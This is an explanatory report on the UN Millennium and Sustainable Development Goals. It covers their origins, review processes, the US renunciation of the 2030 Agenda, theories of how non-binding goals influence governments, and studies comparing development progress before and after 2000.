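# Governing through global goals and the measured impact of the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals

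## What the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals are

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are two sets of development aims that United Nations member states have agreed on since 2000. The eight MDGs covered poverty, schooling, health and a few related matters, and most had a deadline of 2015. The seventeen SDGs replaced them, cover a much wider range of issues and mostly run to 2030. Neither set is a treaty, so a government that misses a goal breaks no law and no court can order it to do better.

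In governing through goals, states and other actors jointly agree on non-binding aims, with targets and dates, where they might otherwise have written legal rules. Scholars disagree about whether this changes anything, partly because they use the same numbers to answer different questions.

### Goals, targets and indicators

*Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Friedman, 2013) lists the eight MDGs in this order: extreme poverty and hunger; primary education; gender equality; child mortality; maternal health; HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases; the environment; and a "global partnership for development". The last goal was mainly about aid, trade and debt.

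Each goal had targets, which were specific and usually dated results, and each target had indicators, the statistics used to track it. The second MDG, for example, was universal primary education, and its target was for children everywhere to be able to complete primary school by 2015. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, by Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, lists the target's indicators as the rates of primary school enrolment and completion and the literacy rate among people aged 15 to 24, with separate figures for each sex. Officials used these indicators to judge whether a country was "off track" on the goal.

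Indicators only imperfectly measure what people care about. An enrolment rate rises when more children sign up for school, whether or not they learn much there, and Friedman records a worry that the focus on enrolment might lower the quality of education. The literacy rate reflects some of what pupils learn, but only after they have grown up. Critics also doubted that anyone could accurately measure maternal deaths, malaria or tuberculosis in the first place.

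### Who wrote the MDGs, and for whom

Little in the MDGs was new in 2000. Friedman traces many of the targets and indicators to international conferences of the previous decade. In 1990, heads of state at the World Summit for Children set ten-year goals for children's health, nutrition and education, and another conference launched a worldwide movement for basic education. The programme from the 1994 population conference included many of the areas that later became MDGs. In 1998, four international bodies, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank, founded a partnership to halve malaria cases and deaths by 2010.

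The most direct predecessor of the MDGs is the International Development Goals, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in 1996 to shape its members' aid policies. Bisbee and colleagues, who rely here largely on the development scholar David Hulme, describe the two sets of goals as nearly identical in content. By their account, the donors set the targets with fairly minimal input from the countries that received the aid, and chose concrete aims that would appeal to the public at home. Donors had some reason to want that appeal, since official development assistance (ODA), the OECD's term for government aid to developing countries, had been falling in the late 1990s.

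In September 2000 the leaders of 189 countries adopted the Millennium Declaration at a UN summit. The Declaration was a general political statement that contained several numerical commitments but did not list the eight Millennium Development Goals. Officials agreed on the precise indicators, and on several of the goals themselves, only at a World Bank seminar in 2001. In September of that year the UN Secretary-General published goals and targets in a report known as the Road Map, whose drafters wanted a short, stable list that a broad audience could understand.

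The MDGs were only partly a joint promise of the world's governments. Every government at the summit backed the Declaration, but donors and the staff of international organisations chose most of the measures of progress, which applied mostly to poor countries. Bisbee and colleagues note that the precise targets were explicitly meant to hold states accountable, above all those that received aid, and that only the indicators for the eighth goal measured donors' generosity. Most national aid agencies endorsed the goals soon after they were released, with the United States a notable exception.

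### How the SDGs differ

The SDGs originated at the 2012 UN Conference on Sustainable Development in Rio de Janeiro. Governments negotiated the text themselves, first in a working group of the General Assembly and then among all member states. The 193 member states adopted the goals unanimously in September 2015, according to AP's *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals*. General Assembly resolution 70/1, usually called the 2030 Agenda, contains the 17 goals, 169 targets and a framework for follow-up.

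According to *The Sustainable Development Goals at 10* (Faude and Taggart, 2025), the SDGs break with the MDGs by applying to all nations, whatever their income, and by tying economic development to environmental and social problems. Norway and Switzerland therefore report to the UN on their own progress in the same format as Malawi and Togo.

The SDGs cover far more than the MDGs. They keep poverty, hunger, health, schooling and gender equality, and add energy, jobs and growth, industry, inequality, cities, consumption, climate, the oceans, life on land, and peace and justice. Safe water, which was one target under the MDGs' environmental goal, became a goal of its own. The education goal now includes secondary school and the quality of teaching. These additions answered complaints about what the MDGs had left out (Friedman mentions equality and agriculture), but the resulting 169 targets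 are far more than the short list that the Road Map's drafters had in mind.

### The follow-up machinery

Governments discuss their progress at the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, which the General Assembly established in July 2013 to replace an older commission. The Forum meets every year under the UN's Economic and Social Council, and every fourth year under the General Assembly as well, for an SDG Summit. Two summits have taken place so far, in 2019 and 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026). At the next one, in September 2027, the Assembly will also open negotiations on whatever follows the SDGs after 2030, according to IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026).

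Each annual session examines a few goals in depth. In July 2026 these were water, energy, industry, cities and partnerships. Most of the rest of the programme is voluntary national reviews, in which governments report on their own progress towards the SDGs. Thirty-six countries presented reviews in 2026.

The United Nations (2026) published an automatic transcript of the last afternoon, which gives a fair idea of what a review involves. Egypt and Rwanda had ten minutes each. Egypt's minister, presenting the country's fourth review, described it as an instrument of planning and budgeting. Rwanda's finance minister said his country's review covered 148 indicators. Other delegations then had two minutes each. Côte d'Ivoire, Pakistan and Indonesia offered congratulations and asked friendly questions. The pointed questions came from a representative of non-governmental organisations, who asked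 Egypt about debt payments that crowd out investment, the price of electricity and the shrinking supply of water per person. The Forum does not grade or judge the reviews.

By 2025, 190 of the 193 UN member states had presented at least one review, according to Lafortune and Sachs, who work for a UN-backed network that promotes the goals. The United States was one of the three that had not.

### What "non-binding" means

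The 2030 Agenda is a General Assembly resolution, which makes it a recommendation. Governments that supported it made a political commitment, and they may pursue it in their own way, partly, late or not at all without breaking international law. A treaty, by contrast, legally binds the states that ratify it, and a state that ignores its treaty duties violates international law even if nobody can enforce them.

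Diplomats are careful to distinguish voluntary texts from legally binding ones. When the 2026 Forum adopted its closing declaration, Iran's delegate stated for the record that the text was voluntary and that Iran did not consider itself committed to anything in it that conflicted with its national laws, priorities or values. Guatemala's delegate said that a passage on cross-border cooperation created no new legal obligations. Paraguay's delegate said that the Convention on Biological Diversity is a legally binding treaty, while the Kunming-Montreal framework, a set of biodiversity goals that the treaty's members later agreed on, is a political document that changes none of the duties under the treaty. The SDGs are also political rather than legally binding, so any influence they have on governments must come from something other than the law.

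### The United States' rejection of the SDGs

A commitment of this sort is also easy to renounce. On 4 March 2025 the American delegate Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and the SDGs and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. Besheer (2025), in *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*, reports that the Assembly was voting on an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, and that the United States voted against it because the text mentioned the goals. AP called the renunciation one of the first by any country, and possibly the first.

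In a June 2025 explanation of its position on the plan of the UN's housing and cities programme, the United States (2025) objected to the goals as a form of "soft global governance" inconsistent with the sovereignty of states. The goals are not binding, so the United States seems to think that they influence what governments do anyway. Supporters of the goals seem to agree.

Opposition then became routine. In a recorded vote in July 2025, 154 countries supported the Forum's declaration reaffirming the 2030 Agenda and only the United States and Israel opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Concluding High-level Political Forum, Member States Adopt Ministerial Declaration Reaffirming Unwavering Commitment* (2025). In the Assembly's disarmament committee later that year, the United States dissociated itself from parts of sixteen draft resolutions because of language on the SDGs, gender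 or a 2024 UN agreement called the Pact for the Future, as its *Explanation of vote* records. It also voted against a resolution on the aftermath of the Chornobyl nuclear disaster. Kyiv Post's *US Votes Against UN Resolution on Chornobyl Disaster* quotes an American diplomat as explaining that the United States objected to the references to the 2030 Agenda, and that its vote had nothing to do with Ukraine or nuclear safety.

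There is no sign of a reversal in 2026. A presidential memorandum of 7 January, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered American agencies to leave 66 international bodies and agreements. They include the UN climate convention, which is a treaty, and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, whose head presented the annual SDG progress report at that summer's Forum. The SDGs are not on the list, and could hardly be, because they are neither a treaty that a state can quit nor an office that it can stop funding.

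The declaration of the July 2026 Forum, which again reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, passed without a vote, and the United Nations transcript contains no American statement on it. This is the only possible sign of a softer American position, and it more likely means that the United States had lost interest in the Forum after the January order, though the transcript doesn't settle this. In November 2026 the United States was again voting against several development resolutions in the Assembly's economic committee, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports, though it may have had reasons unrelated to the SDGs.

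### Three questions about the goals

People who ask whether the MDGs or the SDGs "worked" may be asking whether the world or a given country met the target, whether progress sped up after governments adopted the goals, or whether the goals caused the change. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

The fourth MDG aimed to cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds between 1990 and 2015, a fall of roughly 4.4% a year. If a country's rate was already falling by 5% a year in 1990 and kept falling at that pace, it would be down by 72% in 2015. The country would have met the target even though its progress did not change when the MDGs were introduced.

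In a hypothetical country, the death rate falls by 1% a year through the 1990s and by 3% a year from 2000 on. This tripling is a large acceleration, meaning a faster rate of progress after a date than before it. But the death rate falls by only 43% over the whole period, so the country misses the target by a wide margin.

The 1990 starting point adds to the confusion. Ten of the twenty-five years had already passed when the leaders met in 2000, so any progress countries made in the 1990s counted toward the goals even though they were written later.

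Even the second country's record is little help with the third question, because child deaths there might have fallen faster for another reason, such as the end of a war or rising incomes. To credit the goals, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them, which is called the counterfactual. Researchers can't observe a counterfactual, so they usually estimate it by looking at a similar group that the policy did not reach. Global goals leave hardly any such group, since practically every state signed up at once. Friedman suggests this as one reason why so few people had evaluated the MDGs by 2013, despite the effort that went into monitoring them. Monitoring means tracking the indicators against the targets. The UN's 2026 announcement that 37% of SDG targets were on track or making significant progress was monitoring, so it helps answer only the first question.

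If progress on an indicator sped up before the Millennium Declaration of September 2000, the MDGs cannot have started the speed-up. A later speed-up doesn't prove that the MDGs caused it, because it may have some other cause. A steady rate of progress doesn't prove that the goals did nothing, because they may have sustained progress that would otherwise have slowed, a possibility that Friedman explicitly leaves open.

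The history of the MDGs makes it even harder to establish what would have happened without them. There would still have been global goals, since the children's summit, the malaria partnership and the OECD's 1996 list all came before the MDGs, and the campaigns behind them might well have continued. So if child deaths began to fall faster in, say, 1997, that would be evidence against the MDGs as the cause, though it could still be evidence in favour of governing through goals.

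## Theories of how non-binding goals could change what governments do

No government has to obey the MDGs or the SDGs, so any claim that they changed policy needs to explain how. Political scientists have proposed several explanations. A useful starting point is the contrast between goals and rules that Oran Young, a scholar of environmental politics, drew in a chapter of *Governing through Goals* (Kanie and Biermann, 2017).

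### Rules and goals

In Young's account, rule-makers write requirements and prohibitions for particular actors, with no end date, while goal-setters describe a result they want by a certain date and then campaign to reach it. Rules work if people comply with them. As Vijge, Biermann and colleagues summarise the argument in *Governance through Global Goals*, goals need enthusiastic support from a wide range of actors, who then govern themselves.

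According to *Rules to Goals* (Kanie, Griggs and colleagues, 2019), which Young co-wrote, rule-makers rely on monitoring, ways to settle disputes, and penalties, while goal-setters expect those who sign up to set priorities, pool resources, create or adapt institutions, and get others to join in. Governments can agree on goals quickly because goals leave out the prohibitions and penalties that governments would otherwise argue about.

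Rules can work well, as in the standard example of the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But Kanie and colleagues point out that negotiations over rules often become intractable. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, it took more than ten years to reach a new agreement. Multinational companies may also be beyond the reach of those who make the rules.

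Rules are probably easiest to write when negotiators can name the harmful act and the people who commit it, as when a treaty bans a list of chemicals. A treaty can't do much about deaths in childbirth, because they depend on midwives, roads, blood supplies and much else that varies from place to place, so it makes more sense to agree on the result and let each government work out the means. A country that saves its own mothers' lives also keeps the benefit, whatever its neighbours do. Goals look less promising for problems such as greenhouse gas emissions, where a government gains by holding back while others act.

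Many governments seem to care about legal force, since they were bitterly disappointed when the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference produced only a political agreement. A government can also endorse a non-binding goal without asking its parliament, which makes agreement easier but gives the goal less standing at home. But Vijge and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, who argues that some political agreements, including the Copenhagen one, influenced states more than legal agreements did. They add that a non-binding text can be more precise than a legally binding one. Some SDG indicators, for example, are more exact than the treaty language on the same subject.

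Goals can also be more ambitious than the duties governments would accept. Kanie and colleagues recommend starting from what is necessary and working backwards to the present, because forecasts that extend current trends in a straight line can be badly wrong. Their example is renewable energy, whose share of the world's supply was doubling every five and a half years.

### Four features and five conditions

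In *Global Governance by Goal-Setting*, Biermann, Kanie and Kim (2017) attribute four features to the way the UN governs through the SDGs. The goals are separate from the international legal system, the international institutions behind them are weak, they are set through an inclusive process, and states have wide leeway in how they carry them out.

Vijge and colleagues use "weak institutions" to mean bodies with no legal authority, little money, and no power to settle disputes or enforce anything. The High-level Political Forum fits this description. Inclusiveness refers mainly to how governments wrote the SDGs. General Assembly working groups usually meet in private, but the one that drafted the SDGs held open sessions and took in views from scientists and civil society. Critics reply that being invited to speak did not necessarily give participants influence over the text. The term "inclusive"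 fits the MDGs poorly, given who wrote them.

In the same paper, Biermann and colleagues list five conditions for success. States should formalise their commitments, strengthen the related global institutions, translate the global aims into national ones, integrate policies across sectors, and keep the arrangements flexible. They call for integration because the goals can conflict. Clearing forests to feed nine billion people, for instance, advances the goal on hunger but sets back those on climate and life on land. Ministries that compete for budgets are badly placed to settle such conflicts. Japan's first SDG plan contained around 140 policies, each under a single government body.

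The first two conditions are in tension with the four features. If states formalised their commitments and built stronger institutions, the SDGs would lose part of what supposedly makes them distinctive and look more like a system of rules. Biermann and colleagues seem to regard non-binding goals as a start that other measures must complete. Sachs (2015), an economist and one of their best-known advocates, likewise calls stating the goals "merely the first step", to be followed by good policy design, money, new institutions and measurement.

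A more basic objection is that three of the four features describe only what governing through goals lacks: binding force, a strong institution behind it and limits on what governments may do. A summit communiqué that nobody reads lacks these too. Only the fourth feature, an inclusive process, gives anyone a reason to act, because people may feel bound by a text they helped to write.

Critics have therefore offered a positive account of the working parts:

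- **Targets** give a government something specific to promise, and officials a date to plan around.
- **Indicators** let outsiders compare the promise with the result.
- **Norms** are principles that accompany the goals, such as the pledge to "leave no one behind", which people can invoke when a national average improves but the poorest gain nothing.
- **Processes** such as the national reviews are regular occasions for governments to explain themselves, learn from one another and find partners.

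This theory is better because researchers can test it. If the indicators matter, for example, goals with good data should have more effect than goals without. But the theory doesn't explain why a minister would care about any of these things.

### What a goal would have to add

In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, a study of environmental treaties, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) argue that because aspirational goals have no legal force and bring no money of their own, they can affect policy only through knowledge. In their model, some governments would benefit from a costly policy but hold back because they don't know enough about other states' intentions, the science or what is right. A keener group of governments gets a goal into an international agreement. The hesitant governments gain the missing knowledge from the goal and change their minds, and their support proves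 decisive.

A goal can work this way only if the hesitant governments already have something to gain from the policy and learn something from the goal that they couldn't easily have learned elsewhere. A government that opposes the policy because it would lose from it has no reason to change course. The development goals can influence governments somewhat more easily than an environmental ideal can, because aid donors can attach money to them.

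### Social pressure from published comparisons

Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, propose a theory of why governments respond to ratings. A reputable rater regularly monitors governments and publishes the results as scores or rankings, which let readers compare countries quickly without reading the underlying reports. A bad score may then mobilize campaigners, businesses and voters at home, embarrass the responsible minister or department into trying to improve before the next round, or influence investors and donors abroad. They expect the pressure to be greatest when the rater has high status, the subject has moral weight and there is a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

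Kelley and Simmons tested this on the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which dates from 2001. The report sorts countries into three tiers, and in 2004 the department added a "watch list" between the second and third. Using data from 2000 to 2011, they examined when countries made all forms of trafficking a crime. In any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as countries outside it. Those on the watch list were nearly five times as likely, and those in the bottom tier seven to eight times. A country's first drop into either of these groups roughly doubled its chance of legislating by the third year. Even countries in the top tier were about three times as likely to act as unrated ones, perhaps to protect their reputations.

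Aid does not seem to explain the pattern, since scrutiny was associated with new laws even in countries that received no US aid. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics can't prove causation. Countries outside the report tended to have less known trafficking and so perhaps less reason to legislate, although the size of the problem did not predict new laws. The study is also about whether governments pass laws, which they can do without catching any traffickers. Still, the result is fairly strong evidence that governments notice when someone grades them. In 2008, for example, Pakistan's interior ministry issued a press release to take credit for getting the country off the watch list.

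The UN goals lack much of what made the American trafficking report effective. Nobody grades governments at the Forum, and governments choose when to appear there. Kelley and Simmons's *Introduction* (2019), which opens a journal symposium on such ratings, however, puts most weight on comparisons that recur. The nearest equivalents to the trafficking tiers are the "off track" label that officials applied under the MDGs and the SDG ranking that Lafortune and Sachs's network publishes. Neither has the American government's backing. A government with a poor overall result can also find some successes to publicize among the 169 targets. Vijge and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the national reviews may in time expose poor performers and so do more damage to their reputations.

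### A shared focus

A goal might also help governments and donors that already want to cooperate but don't know where to begin. Suppose one donor could pay for vaccines, another for refrigerators to store them and a health ministry for nurses. None of them would achieve much alone, and there are dozens of problems they could work on. If all three have endorsed a target for child deaths, each can guess that the others will choose to work on that. Game theorists call an option that people expect each other to choose a focal point.

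Benveniste and colleagues doubt that endorsing a goal reveals much about anyone's intentions, because signing up requires little. Many reluctant governments endorse goals mainly to deflect criticism or to receive aid. This doubt is serious when each party would like the others to do the work. It matters less in the vaccine example, where everyone gains by choosing the same problem and nobody has a reason to mislead the others. The number of goals may be a bigger difficulty. Young expects goals as numerous and broad as the SDGs to compete for priority, which would make the short list of MDGs the better focal point.

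In one version of this route, the goal influences only governments that were already keen. They work harder together and later persuade other governments to join through ordinary means such as aid, access to their markets or cheaper technology. German support for solar power arguably worked this way, by lowering the price of panels for everyone. But it is hard to tell how much the goal adds, since these governments already wanted it.

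### Money

A global goal can influence an aid-dependent government through funding, without anyone in the country being shamed or persuaded. Donors endorse the goal and direct their budgets towards it. Officials in the recipient country see which proposals win funding, then rewrite the national plan and move staff accordingly.

Some donors have explicitly tied aid to countries' scores on indicators. Kelley and Simmons describe how the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, selected countries on 17 indicators compiled by outside bodies and helped only those that scored above the median. The MDGs contained no such formula, so any aid incentive to pursue them had to come from donors' own choices.

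A ministry can respond to this incentive by rewording its plan to describe existing work in the language of the goals, without changing its policy. It can also shift effort towards what a target measures and away from related things it doesn't measure, which is the substitution effect. Aid money can explain very little of what governments do in Norway or Switzerland, which receive no aid, so it is a more natural explanation for the MDGs than for the SDGs, which also apply to rich countries.

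### Persuading officials

Officials might also come to want what the goal describes, possibly because they learn from it. A small health ministry may not have the staff to work out which problems are largest or what can be done about them, and a target condenses expert opinion into a form that a busy minister can absorb. Benveniste and colleagues object that experts are unlikely to remain the only people with this knowledge over the decades it takes to meet an ambitious goal.

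Indicators could also teach officials something simply because someone has to collect the figures. Before the American report on human trafficking began, most governments did not systematically gather information on it or would not share it. Kelley and Simmons describe how outside monitoring prompts officials to search records, assign staff and contact private groups that know more than they do. A ministry that starts counting deaths in childbirth may likewise discover a problem it had not noticed.

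Officials may instead adopt the goal because they come to think it proper. The political scientist Iain Johnston, who studied China, argues that states defer to norms when respected foreigners uphold them, partly to avoid a bad reputation and the discomfort of deviating. But Benveniste and colleagues cite a study of development and humanitarian policy in which Joshua Busby found that global aspirations influenced national leaders only when they placed little burden on established interests and fitted values the country already held. If that holds for the UN goals, persuasion will mostly work for those that place little burden on such interests.

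### Ammunition for citizens and campaigners

Once a government has publicly endorsed a target, a newspaper, an opposition party or a patients' group can compare the promise with the latest figure and ask what went wrong. If enough people join in, ministers may decide that inaction would be worse for them than a new policy. After the State Department put Honduras in its second tier in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* told the Honduran government to do better because this was its legal and moral obligation, and not just to protect American cooperation. A campaigner tried to apply the same kind of pressure by questioning Egypt's minister at the 2026 Forum.

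Public pressure requires people who are free to complain, and it works better when they can tell which government failed. It is easier to hold a government responsible for its own country's school completion rate than for a missed global temperature target, because nobody can say how much of that miss is one country's fault. Political scientists have struggled to find evidence that leaders lose public support simply for breaking their word. And campaigners who were strong enough to get a goal adopted might have pressed their governments just as hard without it.

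### Orchestration

The UN can't order a health ministry, a bank or a city to do anything, but it can try orchestration, which means enlisting and supporting other organisations so that they influence the people it wants to reach. It might bypass national governments by giving technical advice and public recognition to a network of mayors, who then change policy in their own cities. It might also try to influence a national government indirectly, by helping a campaign group that puts pressure on it.

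Orchestration is thus more a way to organise the other routes than a separate source of influence. A development bank offers money, a campaign group applies pressure and a network of experts persuades, and the orchestrator tries to direct all of these efforts towards the goals. According to Vijge and colleagues, an orchestrator needs other organisations to see it as legitimate, as expert and as the main meeting point in its field. Scholars often give the Forum as the prime example, though that does not establish whether the UN manages to orchestrate anyone in practice.

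The enlisted organisations have their own interests. By 2019, almost 10,000 companies had joined the UN Global Compact, a network of businesses that commit themselves to the SDGs. A company can sign the commitment, publish a flattering report and leave harmful practices to its subcontractors. Benveniste and colleagues add that private organisations can do little where a centralised or authoritarian government opposes them.

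### Leeway and selective implementation

All of these routes depend on governments deciding for themselves what to do about the goals. This raises the worry of selective implementation, where a government adopts only the goals that fit what it already wanted to do. Vijge and colleagues cite an analysis of the national reviews from 2018, which found that governments were setting up new institutions and realigning their plans, but that very few explained clearly how they would carry the plans out or monitor the results. Indicators can also be less ambitious than the goals they are meant to measure. Two scholars write that the UN expert group on SDG indicators has had to settle for "measuring what we know how to measure".

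Defenders of leeway reply that there would be no agreement without it. Inequality was among the most disputed subjects in the SDG negotiations, yet every country accepted a goal on it, including a very hesitant United States. Vijge and colleagues think this would have been impossible had the goal been binding. They also note that binding agreements allow selectivity too, since countries can decline to join, and the result may be narrow treaties without the states that matter most.

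The other defence of leeway is that countries differ, and leeway lets each government choose measures that suit its circumstances. Vietnam, for instance, added its own target on rural development. Under the MDGs, officials held very poor countries to the same measures as everyone else, and critics complained that this made African countries look like failures despite significant progress.

The argument that governments needed leeway to agree on a universal text is only half convincing. A text that governments accept because it demands nothing of them may also change nothing, and the United States withdrew its signature in less than ten years. The argument that leeway lets governments fit the goals to local conditions is better, provided that one can tell adaptation from evasion. A government is adapting if it adds a target or changes the means, but not if it quietly drops whatever would require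 a new policy.

### What each route predicts

Benveniste and colleagues propose a sensible standard for what counts as an effect. The policy change must be concrete, costly and different from what the government would probably have done anyway. It need not succeed, because a drought or a war can defeat an honest effort. By this standard, we should expect different effects from the different routes.

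| Route | What an observer should see if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | Governments act soon after a poor rating, especially when they have just dropped below a threshold | Rated and unrated countries change at the same pace |
| Shared focus | Donors, agencies and governments converge on the same few problems after adopting the goals, more so under the MDGs than under the SDGs | They remain as scattered as before |
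| Money | Aid moves towards the goals, and the most aid-dependent governments change their budgets most | Aid stays put, or only the wording of plans changes |
| Persuasion | Officials pursue a goal with no money or ranking at stake, and start to collect data they never had | Officials drop the goal as soon as it becomes expensive |
| Campaigners | People quote the goal against their government before the policy changes, mostly where they can speak freely | The policy changes first, or campaigners ignore the goal |
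| Orchestration | Banks, cities and companies that the UN enlists start doing new things | They carry on as before under an SDG label |
| Bolstering keen governments | The leaders exceed their own earlier trend, and others follow later as costs fall or market rules tighten | The leaders continue on the path they were already on |

If selective implementation explains most of how governments respond to global goals, they will pursue the goals closest to their existing plans and spend much as they would have without any goals.

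Young warns that it is relatively easy to connect a goal with the organisations people set up to promote it, but much harder to connect it with progress towards the goal. The SDGs fit this warning. *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?* (Hickmann, Senit and Sun, 2026) reports that the UN, the EU and many governments still use the SDGs in their policy frameworks, but that the world is off track for 2030 and moving backwards on several of the goals.

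## Comparisons of progress before and after the goals were adopted

Most researchers studying whether the MDGs made a difference have compared the pace of progress before and after 2000, because a country can meet a target without speeding up or miss it despite speeding up. They broadly agree that child deaths in the poorest countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, fell faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. They disagree about how much of the acceleration came after the goals were adopted and whether the goals contributed to it.

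### Targets or pace

The official standard for progress was whether a country was on track to meet each target by 2015. In *The Millennium Development Goal Aid Targets, and the Costs of Over-Expectations*, Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2005) reported that by this standard, 42 of 47 African countries were off track for at least half of the targets, and twelve were off track for all of them.

They thought the targets were largely to blame. They found that primary school enrolment since 1960 had followed much the same S-shaped curve in most countries, whether rich or poor, at war or at peace. A typical country that started with half of its children enrolled took about 22 years to reach 70% and nearly 58 years to reach 90%. None of the 90 countries in their data had ever raised enrolment fast enough to get from 80% to 95% in fifteen years, and 38 of them were still below 80% in 2000. A typical country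 also needed about 40 years to cut infant deaths by two thirds, while the MDG on child deaths allowed 25 years.

Burkina Faso is the best example given by Clemens and colleagues. Fewer than half of its children were in primary school, so it was almost certain to miss the target. Yet its enrolment was growing faster than the typical country's had since 1960, and much faster than enrolment in today's rich countries had grown in the nineteenth century. Clemens and colleagues argued that targets of this kind label countries as failures even when they are improving quickly, which could discredit governments whose policies were working and persuade people in donor countries that aid was a waste of money. They wanted each country to have a benchmark based on its own history, and the global target to be the sum of these benchmarks.

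By 2005 the world looked likely to meet its target of halving poverty, almost entirely because of India and China, which received very little aid relative to the size of their economies. The typical African economy would have needed to grow by 7% a year for fifteen years to halve poverty, and only five countries in the world had grown that fast between 1985 and 2000.

*How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured* (Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein, 2010) describes the economist William Easterly's related complaint that the choice of targets was biased against Africa. A target of 100% enrolment demands most from the countries that start lowest, and a target for percentage growth in enrolment would have suited them better. Jan Vandemoortele, who co-chaired the UN group that compiled the MDGs, has written that the targets were global, based on global trends, and that individual countries were never supposed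 to meet them. That may have been his intention, but UN reports continued to apply the targets to regions and countries.

Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein proposed treating the MDGs as a political promise to do more, and so asking whether progress had sped up. For each country, they compared the average yearly change between about 1990 and the early 2000s with the change from then until the latest available year. Only five of 24 indicators improved faster in the later period in at least half of the countries. Access to safe water, which the UN celebrated as an early success, improved in 78% of countries but improved faster than before in only 34%. Child deaths fell in 96% of countries and fell faster than before in 32%. Sub-Saharan Africa did better than the rest of the world on this test, with progress speeding up in at least half of its countries on 16 of the 24 indicators.

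Comparing the pace of progress before and after 2000 is a better test of whether anything changed than checking whether countries met their targets. But it is unfair to countries that were already doing well, because a country where almost everyone has clean water has little room to speed up. It also doesn't show how much of the problem remains, which targets can help measure.

### The year in which each trend changed

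For each trend, Friedman looked for a year in which it changed, using a method called an interrupted time series. The method fits a trend line to yearly data and allows the line to bend or jump in one year. Friedman tried every year from 1992 to 2008, kept the one that fitted best, and checked whether the change was larger than chance would explain. Chance alone will often produce an apparent change when there are seventeen years to choose from, so he made the usual statistical threshold seventeen times as strict.

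The World Bank's database listed 44 MDG indicators, and 19 had enough yearly data for the test. Friedman ran it on all developing countries and on the poorest ones alone, each time with and without the few countries that had an unusually large influence on the results.

With all developing countries included, progress never changed pace on ten of the 19 indicators. It sped up in 2000 or earlier on six, sped up later on one, and slowed down on two. Results were similar in the other datasets, where progress sped up by 2000 on four to six indicators and later on one to three. Infant deaths began to fall faster between 1997 and 1999, and deaths of children under five between 1997 and 2000, depending on the dataset. Friedman treated only changes in 2001 or later as possible effects of the MDGs.

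Debt service, the share of a country's foreign earnings that goes on repaying debt, was the only indicator on which progress sped up after 2000 in all four datasets. Friedman suggests that the MDGs may have helped by building support for the debt relief that the United States and the EU promised at a conference in Monterrey in 2002. But the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had started a debt relief programme for poor countries in 1996 and expanded it in 2000, when 22 countries benefited. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain, because among the poorest countries it moves from 2002 to 2007 once Friedman drops the countries that most affect the result. The progress on debt service is therefore not very strong evidence for the MDGs either.

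Friedman also tested nine indicators that were not part of the MDGs, including food production, military spending and deaths from lung cancer. If these had sped up at the same time as the MDG indicators, the cause would probably have been something broader than the goals. Most didn't change pace, but household spending began to grow faster in 2001 or 2002, which suggests that people in developing countries were getting richer more quickly just as the MDGs began. Friedman chose these nine mainly because the data were available, and concedes that indicators officials had considered for the MDGs and rejected would have made a better comparison.

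The data are a bigger weakness, because statisticians produced many of the yearly figures by estimating values between surveys, which may blur the date of a change. Several changes fall very close to the September 2000 cut-off, so it would be unwise to conclude much from whether they fall just before or just after it. The best-fitting year for tuberculosis is 1999, 2000 or 2001, depending on the dataset, and for total aid it ranges from 1999 to 2002.

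Even so, Friedman's results make it unlikely that the MDGs caused a general acceleration in progress. Half of the indicators didn't accelerate, and the changes in output per worker (1996) and HIV (1996 or 1997) came before the MDGs even allowing for imprecision in the estimated dates. Experienced development staff who saw the results at UN meetings were apparently not surprised, because campaigns on many of these problems had begun in the 1990s.

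### Lives saved compared with earlier trends

McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) reach a much more positive conclusion in *Change of pace*. They estimate that faster progress saved between 20.9 and 30.3 million lives in developing countries by 2015, about two thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than would have on earlier trends. Extreme poverty fell faster in most regions, but they found no systematic speed-up in environmental progress.

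From early 2002, McArthur managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the UN Secretary-General on how to achieve the MDGs, so he was not a neutral observer. *Change of Pace* (2017), the longer working paper by McArthur and Rasmussen behind the article, discloses this role. It also acknowledges the MDGs' failures and states that it doesn't test whether the MDGs had any effect. McArthur's earlier study of child deaths, *Seven Million Lives Saved*, likewise notes that "progress toward the Goals is not the same as progress because of the Goals".

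For each country, McArthur and Rasmussen calculated the average yearly rates of progress before and after the MDGs. They then extended the earlier rate to 2015 and compared the result with what happened. The following table, based on the working paper, shows the change in pace alongside the official targets.

| Indicator | Change from about 1990 to 2015, developing countries | Target met? | Pace after 2000 |
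|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | From 100 to 47 per 1,000 births | No | Faster, mainly in low-income countries |
| Deaths of mothers | Down by less than half | No | Faster in low-income countries, no clear change in middle-income ones |
| Access to safer drinking water | From about 70% to 89% of people | Yes | About the same |
| Access to sanitation | From 43% to 62% of people | No | About the same |
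| Undernourishment | From 24% to 13% of people | Nearly | Faster in the average country, slower in China and India |
| Completing primary school | Short of 100% | No | Faster, mainly in low-income countries |

The world easily met the MDG target for drinking water but missed the one for child deaths. However, progress on child deaths sped up after the goals were adopted, while progress on water slowed. If access to water had kept growing as it did in the 1990s, about 99 million more people would have had it by 2015.

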